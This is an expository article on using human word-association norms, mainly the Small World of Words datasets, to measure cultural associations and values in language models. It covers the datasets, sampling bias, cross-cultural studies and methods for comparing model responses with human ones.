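# Measuring the cultural values of language models with human word-association norms

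## What a word-association test measures and why it is given to language models

A word-association test is a psychological task in which a person sees a word, the cue, and replies with the first words that come to mind, the responses. One person's responses depend on mood and private history, but the pooled responses of thousands of speakers show which ideas a language community connects. These connections can differ a good deal between communities. *ALIGN* (Liu, Manandhar Shrestha and Huang, 2026) reports that, given the cue "red", US respondents offer "danger", "stop" or "anger", while Chinese respondents offer "happiness", "celebration" or "luck".

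*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) traces the word-association test to Francis Galton in 1883 and Carl Jung in 1910. Early in the twentieth century, the American psychologist Grace Helen Kent helped devise a list of emotionally neutral cue words for use with psychiatric patients. Clinicians could compare a patient's responses with those of 1,000 other people to see which were common and which were unusual. Such comparisons use word-association norms, which are published tables showing how many times people gave each response to each cue.

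Researchers now give the same cues to large language models, the programs that write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know whose associations a model reproduces, and whether those associations reveal something about cultural values that its answers to direct questions do not.

### The task

Most of this research takes its human data from the Small World of Words (SWOW), an online project that collects word associations from volunteers in 20 languages. On the project's home page, *Word Association Study*, De Deyne and Storms invite visitors to play a five-minute game in which they give three words in response to each of 18 cues.

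In the German version described by Aeschbach and colleagues, a volunteer first enters their age, gender, native language and education. A cue then appears above three empty fields, and the instructions ask for the first word that comes to mind. In one trial, the cue is "Kälte" (cold), and the participant has typed "Nässe" (wetness) and then "Winter". Earlier responses stay visible in grey. Participants can press one button to mark a cue as unknown and another to end the trial if they can't think of another word. The instructions also tell them to respond only to the cue, not to their own previous entry, and to avoid whole sentences. Each participant sees 14 to 18 cues. The researchers later exclude people who typed phrases or repeated themselves too often, and they correct spelling, so that "Werbungh" counts as "Werbung" (advertising).

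Asking for three responses instead of one brings out weaker links. In the English norms, "beer" makes up 85 per cent of first responses to "brewery", so a single-response test would record little else about breweries. But people sometimes respond to their own previous answer instead of the cue, despite the instructions. Participants who answer "sun" with "moon", for example, are more likely to add "star" than those who first gave another word. Responses to one cue can also influence responses to the next, as Playfoot and Burysek report in *Word association task responses prime associations in subsequent trials*. They cite evidence that instructions and test design also affect what people say, although researchers usually assume that the first word to come to mind marks the strongest link. The norms therefore reflect one particular procedure, which matters when a researcher changes that procedure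 to suit a language model.

### From counts to a network

To turn responses into numbers, researchers count them. Suppose that a cue, "money", has drawn 100 responses. The figures here are invented.

| Response to "money" | Count | Association strength |
|---|---|---|
| bank | 31 | 0.31 |
| cash | 24 | 0.24 |
| rich | 17 | 0.17 |
| work | 12 | 0.12 |
| greed | 9 | 0.09 |
| happiness | 4 | 0.04 |
| three other words, once each | 3 | 0.01 each |

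The association strength between a cue and a response is *f*/*N*, where *f* is the number of times the response occurred and *N* is the total number of responses to that cue. The Small World of Words data page, *Research resources*, describes this as the conditional probability of a response given a cue, and provides it both for first responses only and for all three responses.

The association strength depends on which version of the test is used. Liu and colleagues mention that 32 of 100 participants gave "God" for "church", which is 32 per cent of people. If each participant gave three responses, *N* is 300 and the association strength of "God" is about 0.11. The bottom row of the table matters too, because real norms have a long tail of rare responses. In the German data, 57.5 per cent of the distinct responses occur only once, although together they make up less than 6 per cent of all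 the responses participants typed.

The tables for many cues can be combined into a network. Each word is a node, and an arrow runs from a cue to each of its responses, with the association strength as its weight. Some researchers use the raw count as the weight, and some ignore the direction of the arrow. Suppose that "greed", presented as a cue, draws "money" 25 times in 100 and "selfish" 15 times. The arrow from "greed" to "money" has a weight of 0.25, while the arrow from "money" to "greed" has a weight of 0.09. A path of two arrows now leads from "money" through "greed" to "selfish", although nobody in the invented sample answered "money" with "selfish". The German norms yield a network of 5,877 words and 242,330 arrows. It includes only responses that also served as cues, about two thirds of the total.

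The psychological theory of spreading activation suggests why such indirect paths should matter. Hearing a word activates its concept, and the activation passes along links to neighbouring concepts. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) rely on this theory in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. The English norms give it some support. A similarity measure that compares only the immediate neighbours of two words correlates at 0.64 with people's judgements of how related the words are, and the correlation rises to 0.81 when the measure also follows longer paths.

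### Conceptual associations, evaluative associations and stated values

The responses in the table include both conceptual and evaluative associations. Conceptual associations, such as "bank" and "cash", show what people connect with money, whether or not they like it. Evaluative associations, such as "greed", express approval, disapproval or emotion towards the cue. "Rich" could be either.

The norms interest researchers who study morality because they include evaluative responses. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, give the example of "smoking", which English speakers link strongly with "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". They distinguish between the share of responses that are moral terms and whether those terms lean positive or negative. "Killing" draws many moral terms, mostly negative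 ones such as "crime" and "evil", while "helping" draws "good", "kind" and "nice".

Sorting responses this way takes local knowledge. For example, Chinese speakers may answer "green" with "hat", and Liu and colleagues explain that in Chinese a man who wears a green hat has an unfaithful partner. Someone who didn't know the idiom could take the answer as a remark about clothing. Fixed phrases affect English responses too. *From Word to World* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds that British respondents tend to answer "red" with the idiom "see red", while Australians more often mention "red tape". "See red" at least concerns anger, but "red tape" probably reflects a common phrase rather than how Australians regard the colour.

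Stated values differ from word associations. The World Values Survey, a repeated international questionnaire on values and beliefs, asks people whether they would consider freedom or equality more important if they had to choose. In the figures that Liu and colleagues use, 77 per cent of US respondents chose freedom and 66 per cent of Chinese respondents chose equality. The same study compares associations with the two words. American responses stress individual liberty and patriotic symbols, while Chinese responses stress collective harmony and institutions. These associations seem to fit the survey results, but an association test does not make people rank the two values, so someone can answer "freedom" with "flag" and still consider equality more important.

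### Why a model's associations might resemble anyone's

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of human writing receive higher probabilities. Given the words "When people hear *money*, they think of", a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "bank" and 0.02 to "greed".

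Such a list has the same form as the last column of the table, so it is natural to compare it with human norms. However, a strength of 0.31 in the norms represents 31 responses that people gave, while a model's probability of 0.31 is a prediction about text, not a count of responses from a group of speakers.

How often words appear in the training text can affect a language model's answers even when it should be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, probably because people write "30" more often. It is reasonable to expect word frequency to affect a word-association test too, since the task consists only of producing likely words.

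The same reasoning applies to values as well as numbers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls human-written text "a primary medium for cultural and moral transmission", and its experiments suggest that models learn some moral structure from it. The researchers derived moral axes from short stories and projected the models' internal activity onto those axes. The models separated moral concepts much as human labellers do, and they learned to do so during their initial training on text.

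Liu and colleagues argue that most models learn mainly from English-language text, which over-represents Western perspectives. If so, a model should be more likely to answer "red" with "danger" than with "luck", at least when the cue is in English.

However, Liu and colleagues also say in the same paper that much cultural knowledge is so obvious within a culture that people rarely write it down. A model trained on writing could therefore miss the associations that depend on it. Results from Aeschbach and colleagues hint at this. They predicted how closely related people judge pairs of German words to be. The best predictions from the association norms correlated with the judgements at 0.73 on average, against 0.52 and 0.49 for two models trained on text. The gap varied considerably between sets of word pairs, and both models were tools for representing word meanings, not chatbots. Still,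 human associations seem to reflect more than which words people write near each other.

### The hypothesis and its three inferences

*Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several difficulties with asking a model directly about its values. Well-known moral questionnaires have leaked into training data (contamination), so a model may be repeating published answers. Small changes of wording can change the reply. Some items also make the socially accepted answer obvious, and a model will tend to give that answer when asked, for example, whether it agrees that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. Xiang and colleagues use word associations instead because responding to a cue such as "volunteer" doesn't require a moral judgement.

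This work rests on the hypothesis that associations are less guarded than answers to direct questions. A precedent in research on people is the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reach attitudes that people would not report. It measures how fast someone sorts words into paired categories, for instance a social group together with "good" or with "bad", and takes faster sorting as a sign of a closer link. Free association is not timed and has no fixed categories, but Abramski and colleagues cite evidence that free associations also correlate with stable implicit attitudes. They also consider free association more practical for language models, because a model's output has no obvious counterpart to human reaction times. A person and a model can both respond to the same cue, and researchers can build the same kind of network from each set of responses.

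The word "implicit" can be misleading when applied to a language model. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test for 24 models by having them sort words under "self-interest" or "other-interest". It presents the scores as measures of explicit semantic association rather than unconscious attitudes. Calling a model's word associations "less guarded" can therefore only mean that training it to give acceptable answers has changed its responses to single words less than its responses to questions about values.

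Even if that is so, three inferences lie between a list of responses and a conclusion about a model's cultural values.

Inferring culture from language treats the speakers of a language as members of one culture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they approximate a culture by its main spoken language, using Mandarin for China and English for the United States, although they keep only the American participants from the English norms. Dai and colleagues divide English speakers further, into American, British and Australasian groups. The inference holds only if the differences between such groups come from ways of life, and not merely from vocabulary, idiom or who volunteers for an online word-association test.

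Researchers who infer values from word associations treat what people connect with a concept as a guide to what they consider good or important. Liu and colleagues reason that if links between words reflect deeper values, training a model to reproduce a population's associations should also move it towards that population's judgements. Researchers use "cultural value alignment" to mean how well the values a model expresses fit the distribution of values in a given population. The inference holds only if populations with different associations also have different values, and if the same connection between associations and values exists in models.

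Inferring behaviour from values lets researchers use the test results to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues cite a model that suggested drinking wine after Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. This cultural mismatch appeared in ordinary text, without anyone asking the model about its values. If the inference is sound, a researcher could have predicted this kind of mistake by comparing the model's responses to "prayer" or "evening" with those of Muslim speakers.

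## What human norms show about differences between cultures

Researchers can check whether people's language reflects their culture before they test any model. The evidence comes from the published Small World of Words datasets and a few smaller studies that compare particular groups.

### The published datasets

Small World of Words has released norms in six languages. The Spanish set covers Rioplatense, the variety that people speak in Argentina and Uruguay.

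| Dataset | Cues | Participants | People per cue | Responses | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWOW-NL (Dutch) | 12,571 | 70,369 | 100 | 3.65 million | 2003–2010 |
| SWOW-EN (English) | 12,292 | 83,864 | 100 | up to 3.68 million | 2011–2018 |
| SWOW-RP (Rioplatense Spanish) | 13,546 | 61,106 | 70 | over 3.6 million | 2013–2022 |
| SWOW-ZH (Mandarin Chinese) | 10,024 | 30,504 | 55 | up to 1.65 million | 2016–2023 |
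| SWOW-DE (German) | 5,877 | 22,026 | 55 | 0.87 million | 2012–2025 |
| SWOW-SL (Slovene) | 1,000 | over 1,100 | about 20 | up to 60,000 | until November 2024 |

The Dutch figures come from *Better explanations of lexical and semantic cognition* (De Deyne, Navarro and Storms, 2012). The Rioplatense response total comes from *The "Small World of Words" free association norms for Rioplatense Spanish* (Cabana, Zugarramurdi and colleagues, 2024). The participant count for that dataset comes from *The Pandemic in Words* (Laurino, De Deyne and colleagues, 2023) and includes a few per cent of volunteers whom the researchers later excluded. Table figures marked "up to" assume three responses each time a person saw a cue, although people sometimes left a field blank. For Slovene, the project lists 19,898 responses, but these contain more than 37,000 different cue-response pairs, so each listed response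 must be one person's whole answer to a cue, of up to three words.

The number of people per cue limits what the norms can show. One person is 1 per cent of those who saw a cue in the English data but about 5 per cent in the Slovene data, so a researcher can't easily distinguish a weak link that many Slovenes share from one that comes from a single volunteer's personal memory.

Each cue list grew partly out of its own speakers' responses, so the lists are not translations of one another. De Deyne and colleagues began with words for such things as animals, artefacts and actions, then added the most frequent responses as new cues. The German team started with 1,036 words in 2012 and added another batch each time at least 60 people had responded to every cue in the previous one. This approach gives good coverage of each language, but anyone comparing two languages cue by cue must first find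 the words that both lists contain.

Fourteen of the 20 languages in the Small World of Words project have no published data. The language menu on the project's website lists twelve of them: Arabic, Cantonese, French, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Turkish, Vietnamese and a Spanish version separate from the Rioplatense one. Some unpublished collections are already large. De Deyne, Cabana, Armstrong and colleagues describe Spanish norms with 1 million responses to 5,000 cues from 20,000 people. Researchers can ask the project for unfinished files, and anyone can look up the strongest responses on its website. Unpublished norms could also provide a cleaner test of language models, because the models' training data are less likely to contain them.

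So far, though, five of the six published languages are European in origin and the sixth is Mandarin, so researchers using these datasets can't compare a model with Arabic, Hindi or Swahili speakers responding in their own languages.

### What speakers of the six languages share

Aeschbach and colleagues counted how often each response occurred across all cues in a dataset and listed the ten most frequent in each language. They suggest that this frequency can measure cultural importance. The table shows five words that recur often, with their rank in each language where they reach the top ten.

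| Response | German | English | Dutch | Rioplatense Spanish | Slovene | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| water | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| work | 3 | 9 | – | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| food | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| love | 8 | 8 | – | 3 | 10 | – |

Only "money" appears in all six top-ten lists. "Music" is second in German. "Pain" appears only in the Dutch and Rioplatense lists, and "cute", "teacher", "game" and "friend" appear only in the Mandarin list.

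Such a list doesn't establish that Germans are devoted to music or Argentines to love, because the ranks depend heavily on the cues. A dataset with many cues about education will produce "school" more often, whatever its speakers think of school. The Slovene ranks rest on only 1,000 cues. The participants matter as well. "School" ranks fourth in German, perhaps partly because the German team recruited some participants through university lectures. Aeschbach and colleagues present the comparison as preliminary.

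They also compared the shape of the association networks in five of the languages, leaving out Slovene because its dataset was too small. To make the comparison fair, they took the 5,877 cues that occurred most often as responses in each language and sampled 55 people's answers to each. They calculated a clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a word are also linked to each other. It was between 0.11 and 0.14 in every language, compared with 0.01 in a random network the size of the German one. The English network had the most arrows, 311,682, and the German one the fewest, but on every measure all five languages were within about 24 per cent of the highest value.

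The researchers take this as a sign that the structure has a strong universal component. That seems reasonable, but these measures don't capture which words are connected. If every English speaker who now answers "money" with "greed" answered "freedom" instead, the clustering coefficient might hardly change. Two communities could have networks of the same shape and disagree about nearly every concept in them. The top-ten lists have a similar weakness, because two groups can say "money" equally often in response to different cues. Neither result is strong evidence against cultural differences. To find those, researchers need to compare responses to matching cues, which Aeschbach and colleagues recommend as a next step.

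### Studies that compare groups directly

The psychologists Lorand Szalay and James Deese described this way of comparing cultures in their 1978 book *Subjective Meaning and Culture*, before the large datasets existed. They used "subjective meaning" for what a word brings to mind for the people who use it, including its emotional colouring, as opposed to its dictionary meaning. Participants wrote as many responses to a word as they could in one minute. The researchers scored earlier responses higher, then pooled the scores within each group and compared the groups. One argument for the method is that people giving associations don't have to inform or persuade a listener, so their responses can include connections that ordinary conversation leaves out.

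A difference between two such groups could still come from their languages. Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea reduced this problem in *Demographic-Aware Word Associations* (2017) by using English cues in both India and the United States. They collected responses to about 300 cues from more than 800 men and women, and found significant differences between the groups. Because everyone worked in English, translation can't explain the differences between the countries, although Indian and American English have different idioms. However, the study left out the many Indians who don't speak English, and their associations may differ more from Americans' than those of Indians who do.

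Ke and De Deyne (2024), in *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures*, held both the language and the surroundings constant. Their final sample was 152 first-year students at the University of Melbourne. Of these, 83 were native English speakers and 69 were native Chinese speakers who identified as culturally Chinese and had lived in Australia for less than seven years. For each of 42 common English nouns, the students rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each of a set of SWOW-EN responses was associated with the noun. They did not produce associations of their own.

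The researchers then checked whether each student's ratings were closer to the average pattern of the English speakers or to that of the Chinese speakers, leaving the student's own ratings out of the average. If language background made no difference, students would match their own group about half the time. They matched it more often for all 42 nouns. The evidence was strong for 40 of them, and for 31 the results were more than 100 times as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't. Gender mattered much less. The same test found evidence of a difference between men and women for only eight nouns, and that evidence was at least moderate for only three.

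In a second analysis, the researchers grouped the students by their ratings, ignoring their language. For 29 of the nouns, the students fell into two or more clusters, which the researchers interpret as different concepts behind the same word. Of the 64 clusters for these nouns, 41 showed at least slight evidence that one language group was over-represented, and about a third of all 64 showed strong evidence. For "satire", for example, one cluster, 68 per cent English speakers, gave higher ratings to "comedy", "humor" and "joke", while the other, 75 per cent Chinese speakers, gave higher ratings to "mean", "rude" and "cruel".

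The "satire" result looks like an evaluative difference, since one group stressed the fun and the other the cruelty, but it might also reflect how people learn a second language. Students who scored higher on an English vocabulary test gave ratings closer to those of native English speakers (correlation 0.47). A student who knows "satire" mainly from textbooks could miss its lighter side without coming from a culture that disapproves of it. Familiarity with the nouns explained little, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a person can find a word familiar without knowing all its connotations.

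The study may also understate cultural differences, because students rated only responses from the English norms, which could not include associations that only Chinese speakers make.

Emotional nouns didn't divide the two groups more than neutral ones, and abstract nouns didn't divide them more than concrete ones. If differences in values were the main reason the groups diverged, the emotional nouns should have divided them more. Ke and De Deyne acknowledge that forty-two nouns are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that groups can differ in their associations across the whole vocabulary, including words that have little to do with right and wrong.

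Another approach is to search for the words that matter most to a culture, which linguists call cultural keywords. Examples include "gezellig" in Dutch (roughly cosy or convivial) and "душа" in Russian (soul). Scholars have usually identified them by studying a single language closely. In *A Computational Approach to Identifying Cultural Keywords Across Languages*, Lim, Stuart and colleagues (2024) instead compare word frequencies. A word is a candidate if people use it unusually often compared with related words in other languages.

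Lim and colleagues applied this method to collections of text and to word-association data, and the results from the two sources supported each other. The method found obvious cases, such as "Amsterdam" in Dutch, but also "hati", the Indonesian word for heart, which linguists had already proposed as a keyword. This match with the linguists' proposal is some of the better evidence that associations contain cultural information, because the linguists had reached their conclusion by other means. However, frequency can't establish why a word matters. Dutch speakers mention Amsterdam because it is their capital, so its frequency reveals little about their values. "Hati" also forms part of everyday expressions such as "hati-hati", which means "be careful", so its frequency need not come only from talk about feelings.

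### Differences in words that are not differences in values

The problem with "hati" can arise with other words too. Two groups may give different responses because their languages differ, as with the Chinese idiom about a green hat. Native speakers can spot idioms fairly easily, but other effects of language are harder to notice.

Sometimes two groups have different words for the same thing. Many Argentines call a swimming pool "pileta", while Uruguayans say "piscina". Laurino and colleagues compared responses from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because the later group contained a much larger share of Argentines, they first replaced the Argentine variants with Uruguayan ones. Otherwise, the difference in vocabulary could have been mistaken for a change in what people associate with summer.

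Languages also divide meanings differently. The Slovene top ten contains both "delo" (work) and "služba" (job), while Mandarin speakers can use 工作 for either. Counts for a single Slovene word therefore understate how often Slovenes think of work. "Food" may be missing from the Mandarin list for a similar reason, since speakers can choose between 食物 (food) and 饭 (a meal, or cooked rice). Even close translations can carry different feelings. Ke and De Deyne point out that "impressed" is usually positive in English, while the Italian "impressionato" is more negative. A researcher who treated the two as the same cue would find a difference in emotion that comes from the words rather than from the experience of admiring someone.

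The form of a word can also prompt a response. Some participants in the English study treated the cue as the start of a longer word and answered "pot" with "-ato", which the researchers recorded as "potato". Compound words create more opportunities for this. A German speaker might answer "Hand" with "Handschuh" (glove, literally "hand-shoe") because one word contains the other. The Chinese words for computer (电脑, "electric brain") and telephone (电话, "electric speech") share their first character, so if Chinese speakers connect the two more often than English speakers do, the reason could be the shared character rather than a different attitude to technology.

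The researchers' own editing adds a few differences. The German team converted regional spellings to the standard used in Germany. It also used a language model to correct the 2.8 per cent of responses that ordinary spelling checks had failed to recognise. On a test set, 66 per cent of the model's corrections were right. The effect on the norms as a whole must be small, and users can restore the original responses. The editing of the Mandarin release matters more for research on values, because its compilers masked 85 taboo words among the responses and deleted 19 from the cues. Anyone studying disgust, sex or insults would therefore find less material in Mandarin than Chinese speakers produced.

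Cross-cultural comparison is still possible, but it is more reliable when based on several responses with related meanings than on a single unusual response, which may come from a set phrase or a shared syllable. For example, Chinese responses to "red" include "happiness", "celebration" and "luck". These words have no common form, so they probably reflect how people use the colour in weddings and festivals.

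### Whose associations the norms contain

The German team recruited volunteers through advertisements on public transport, on the radio, in newspapers and elsewhere. *The SWOW-SL project*, by Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, describes a Slovene campaign that used social media, posters and stickers. Such methods reach far more people than a laboratory study would, but they don't produce a representative sample. The table describes the participants in the four datasets with the most detailed published figures.

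| Dataset | Women | Language background | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWOW-NL | 66% | mostly Belgian | not published |
| SWOW-EN | 62% | 50% American, 13% British, 11% Canadian, 5% Australian | 81% have a degree |
| SWOW-RP | 84% | 51% Argentine, 42% Uruguayan | about half have been to university |
| SWOW-DE | 71% | 75% German, 15% Swiss or Liechtenstein, 3% Austrian | 65% have a degree |

The education figures for English and German cover only the participants who reported their education, about 40 per cent of the English sample and 74 per cent of the German one. The German sample is far more educated than the German population. Aeschbach and colleagues cite official figures in which 33 per cent of people over 15 have a higher-education degree.

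The Dutch norms (SWOW-NL) show that a language label can be misleading. De Deyne and colleagues recruited their first participants among students at the Belgian universities of Leuven and Ghent. Of the 71,380 participants, only 6,875 said they were Dutch speakers from the Netherlands, though the team began asking this only partway through. A model that closely matched SWOW-NL would therefore resemble educated Flemish Belgians more than the Dutch.

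An uneven sample can also create an apparent cultural difference where none exists. Suppose that in every country, 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men answer a cue with "family". About 18.4 per cent of the Rioplatense sample, which is 84 per cent women, would give that answer, compared with 16.2 per cent of the English sample, which is 62 per cent women. Rioplatense speakers would then seem slightly more attached to the family only because their sample has a larger share of women.

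For a single cue, chance matters more than the makeup of the samples. With 70 people in one sample and 100 in the other, random variation alone could easily move the gap by 12 percentage points in either direction. Over thousands of cues, chance errors tend to cancel out, but a surplus of women or graduates can push many responses the same way, so who took part matters more when a researcher averages over a whole dataset.

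Ke and De Deyne found that gender affected far fewer nouns than language did, which is somewhat reassuring. But their participants were all students at the same university, so they could not measure the effect of education. Education seems likely to matter for cues such as "work", "school" or "money", because graduates and people who left school early have different experiences of them.

The releases include each participant's age, gender and education where known, so researchers can select a subgroup or give under-represented people more weight, but the subgroups soon become tiny. Of the 55 people who responded to each German cue, about 41 on average were from Germany, eight from Switzerland or Liechtenstein and two from Austria, too few to represent that country. In the English data, keeping only the Americans still leaves about 50 people per cue, but dividing them again by education or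 region would also make the groups too small.

Claims about "a culture" should therefore be narrower than the names of the datasets suggest. Claims based on SWOW-EN apply to well-educated English-speaking volunteers, about half of them American, and those based on SWOW-DE apply to mostly female, mostly graduate volunteers from the German-speaking countries. Comparing the two can still be informative, because the samples are skewed in similar ways and some of the bias may cancel out. Neither dataset can show how closely a model's associations match those of people who rarely go online or would never volunteer for a language study.

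The norms also depend on when they were collected. Laurino and colleagues compared Rioplatense responses from 2013 to March 2020 with others from December 2020 to April 2022. Words related to the pandemic gained more new responses than unrelated control words did. For example, people in the later period responded to "isolated" with "coronavirus" and "quarantine". The mix of Argentines and Uruguayans also changed between the two periods, but the comparison with control words makes it less likely that this change alone explains the result. Some of the differences between the Dutch norms, which end in 2010, and the Mandarin norms, which begin in 2016, could therefore be due to the gap in time. Aeschbach and colleagues have not tested for such effects in the German data, which took 13 years to collect.

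## How associations are drawn from a model and compared with human ones

To find out which speakers a model resembles, researchers need its associations in the same form as the human norms. Some give the model the instructions that human participants received, run it many times and count its responses. Others list candidate words and calculate the probability the model assigns to each one as a response to the cue.

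### Sampling responses and scoring candidates

Sampling yields the same kind of data as the human test, so researchers can clean and count a model's responses much as they do people's. It also works with commercial models whose makers don't release the underlying probabilities. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) describes repeated prompting as a way to approximate those probabilities. If a model gives "bank" a probability of 0.30 as a response to "money", about 30 of 100 runs should produce it, give or take four or five. Sampling is less dependable for rare responses, because a word with a probability of 0.01 has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

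The method assumes that a model's reply to the instructions reveals its own links between words, but the model might instead be predicting what a participant in a psychology experiment would type. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon* that prompting may bring in this kind of judgement about language and obscure the model's own links.

Dai and colleagues score a fixed list of candidate words because they doubt that imitating the human procedure captures the associations of a whole group. They tried reading the most probable responses directly, but many were tokens that formed only part of a word, such as "un" and "ther". A fixed list avoids this problem because the researchers know which whole words to look for. It also gives rare words a score without thousands of runs.

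There is some indirect evidence that the probabilities contain information that a single answer leaves out. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, had models rate words on numerical scales, such as 1 to 9 for how exciting a word is. The average of all possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, generally matched human ratings better than the most probable rating did.

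Candidate scoring can only find associations that are on the researchers' list. Suppose a model's most likely response to "money" is a word that no person gave. If the list contains only human responses, scoring will rank those words and miss the model's top response, which sampling would quickly reveal.

### How Xiang and colleagues sampled Llama

Xiang and colleagues give the most carefully documented example of sampling. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, and 12,216 cues from the English norms. Their prompt repeats the text shown to human volunteers, which says that an adult knows about 40,000 words and asks what these mean to "people like you and me". The prompt then asks for the first three words that come to mind, separated by commas. They ran each cue 100 times, for a total of over 1.2 million runs.

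Giving a model the same instructions as people makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much the model's responses would change with different wording. Whatever the instructions, a model's second response always depends partly on its first, while people only sometimes let one response lead to the next.

The researchers also had to choose a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1, the model draws each token with the probability it has calculated. At any other temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on an invented model with only three possible responses to "money".

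| Response to "money" | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.908 | 0.600 | 0.466 |
| cash | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.335 |
| greed | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.199 |

At a low temperature, the model gives its most probable response nearly every time. A high temperature makes the other responses more likely but doesn't change the ranking of responses by probability.

Xiang and colleagues tuned the temperature on 400 randomly chosen cues, using two measures. The first was variety, the total number of different words in the responses. The second was split-half reliability, which estimates how similar the results would be if someone repeated the whole collection. They randomly split the responses to each cue into two halves, calculated the association strengths in each half and correlated them. Because half the data gives a noisier result than all of it, they adjusted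 the correlation *r* upwards with the formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For example, a correlation of 0.80 between the halves becomes a reliability of 0.89.

At low temperatures, Llama's responses were more consistent and less varied than people's. Raising the temperature brought both reliability and variety closer to the human values, and the best compromise was a temperature of 2.1. Even at that setting, the full network of Llama's responses had 502,174 links between cue words, compared with 963,043 in the human network.

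To compare Llama's associations with human ones, Xiang and colleagues selected 279 cues from a dictionary of moral terms, with equal numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives. They measured precision at K, the share of Llama's K most frequent responses to each cue that also occurred among the human responses. Precision was almost 100 per cent for the most frequent response and fell to just under 80 per cent for the top ten. Nearest neighbours from Word2Vec, an older tool that represents words as lists of numbers, had noticeably lower precision.

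Near-perfect precision doesn't mean that Llama and people have the same most common response, because a response counts as a match if anyone in a group of about 100 people gave it. In the paper's examples, both most often answer "priest" with "church", but they differ on other words. People most often answer "vomit" with "puke", "church" with "steeple" and "prejudice" with "pride" (presumably because of Jane Austen's novel), while Llama most often answers with "nausea", "altar" and "bias". The test also covers only moral vocabulary, so the same precision might not hold for words such as "brewery" or "red".

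### Why 100 runs are not 100 people

A model can match human reliability without matching human diversity. Two halves of a model's responses differ only through random sampling, because every run draws from the same distribution of associations. Two halves of a human sample differ because they contain different people, and each person's response is more like a single draw from their own distribution.

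Repeated runs of a model and a group of people could produce identical counts for a single cue but still differ across cues. Suppose that half of a community is religious and answers "Sunday" with "church" and "death" with "heaven", while the other half answers "football" and "funeral". A model could reproduce both splits exactly. But if each run is separate, nothing connects the runs that produced "church" with those that produced "heaven", so the two groups can't be recovered from the data. Adding participants would bring in people with different lives, whereas adding runs would only give a more precise estimate of the same response probabilities.

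Xiao and colleagues tried to make the runs differ as individual people do. They tested GPT-4o and a larger Llama model, Llama 3.1 70B, in about 1.06 million trials each. They copied each trial from the English norms and told the model the original participant's age, gender, education, dialect and location. They then calculated entropy, which measures how widely the responses to a cue spread over different words. Each additional bit of entropy is equivalent to twice as many equally likely responses.

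GPT-4o's entropy was 2.86 bits below the human level and Llama's was 2.91 bits below. That is about the difference between choosing from 70 equally likely words and choosing from 10. Llama ran at a temperature of 0.6, which probably made its responses less varied, but GPT-4o ran at 1 and its entropy was almost as low.

The personal details had little effect on the models' responses. Human participants with a bachelor's degree gave more varied responses than those who had finished only high school, a difference of 0.31 bits. The difference was 0.05 bits for GPT-4o and too small to distinguish from chance for Llama. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may have contained too little detail. They cite earlier work in which such details typically explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers to subjective tasks.

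Longer descriptions may also lead a model to add traits that the researcher didn't specify. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that telling a model it is 65 years old may also make it write as someone who is retired, in poor health or on a certain income, because those ideas go together in text. A researcher studying the effect of age would then be studying a stereotype of old age. Similarly, a model told to answer as a Chinese person might give the associations that English-language writing attributes to Chinese people.

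### Where models and people overlap

The LLM World of Words is the largest public collection of model responses. Abramski, Improta and colleagues built it to match the English human norms and describe it in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2025). They ran Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times each on every cue. Unlike Xiang and colleagues, they wrote their own short prompt and included an example, in which the cue "sea" leads to "water, beach, sun".

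After cleaning, the collection had 11,545 cues and more than three million responses per model. To compare networks, the team removed words missing from a standard dictionary database and any link that only one person or run had produced. The last two columns below count only links between words that appear in both the human network and the model's.

| Source | Different responses | Human links missing from the model's network | Model's links missing from the human network |
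|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 105,367 | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 41,369 | 69% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15,275 | 84% | 24% |

Haiku mostly made connections that people also make, but it made few of them. Llama used almost as many different words as people did, yet about four in five of its links were absent from the human network. Some of those links may match responses that only one participant gave, which the filtering removed. Others were plainly errors. The models sometimes copied words from the prompt, so Mistral gave "input", "output" and "association" far more often than people did. "Input" is a sensible response to "feedback" but not to "monkey", and no simple filter can separate the two cases. The human data also contain some responses that aren't associations, such as one participant's explanation that they had pressed the wrong key.

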